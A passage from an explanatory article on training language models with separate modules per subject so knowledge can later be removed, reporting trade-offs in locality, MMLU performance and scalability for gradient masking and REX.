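| 2 | 98.3 | 96.4 | 84.5 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 74.6 |

Among designs that used only one phrase length, those with less sharing had better locality and worse generalization. The trade-off isn't strict, because combining three lengths beat using two-token phrases alone on every measure. Adding single tokens damaged locality and brought no benefit.

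Separating whole subjects modestly reduced models' general performance. Selective gradient masking slowed general learning in the Wikipedia model by the equivalent of 5% or 6% of its training compute (the paper gives both figures). With REX, Qwen3.5 scored 5.2 points lower on MMLU than the original model. The REX abstract's figure of "less than 3 points" compares only the versions with and without the extra experts.

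Much of the loss fell on related subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions, but they accounted for 57–75% of REX's decline across three models. This is roughly what we would expect if related subjects share weights, since removing knowledge about viruses will also hurt performance on medicine. It is unclear how much of this decline a perfect method could avoid, because a question about medicine may require the knowledge that the developer wants to remove.

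The size of the models also limits these conclusions. Shilov and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept, and even five billion parameters is small for a current language model. REX worked on larger models, but they had already been trained with shared weights, so it can't show what a large model would lose if its developers kept subjects apart from the start.

The modules also do not separate individual facts. Roland and colleagues gave each subject a module of 49 million weights in an 800-million-parameter model. At that size, a separate module for each of 1,000 facts would require 49 billion weights in total. Much smaller modules might be enough for single facts, but developers would still have to decide before training which facts they might later want to change, and label the text for each one.
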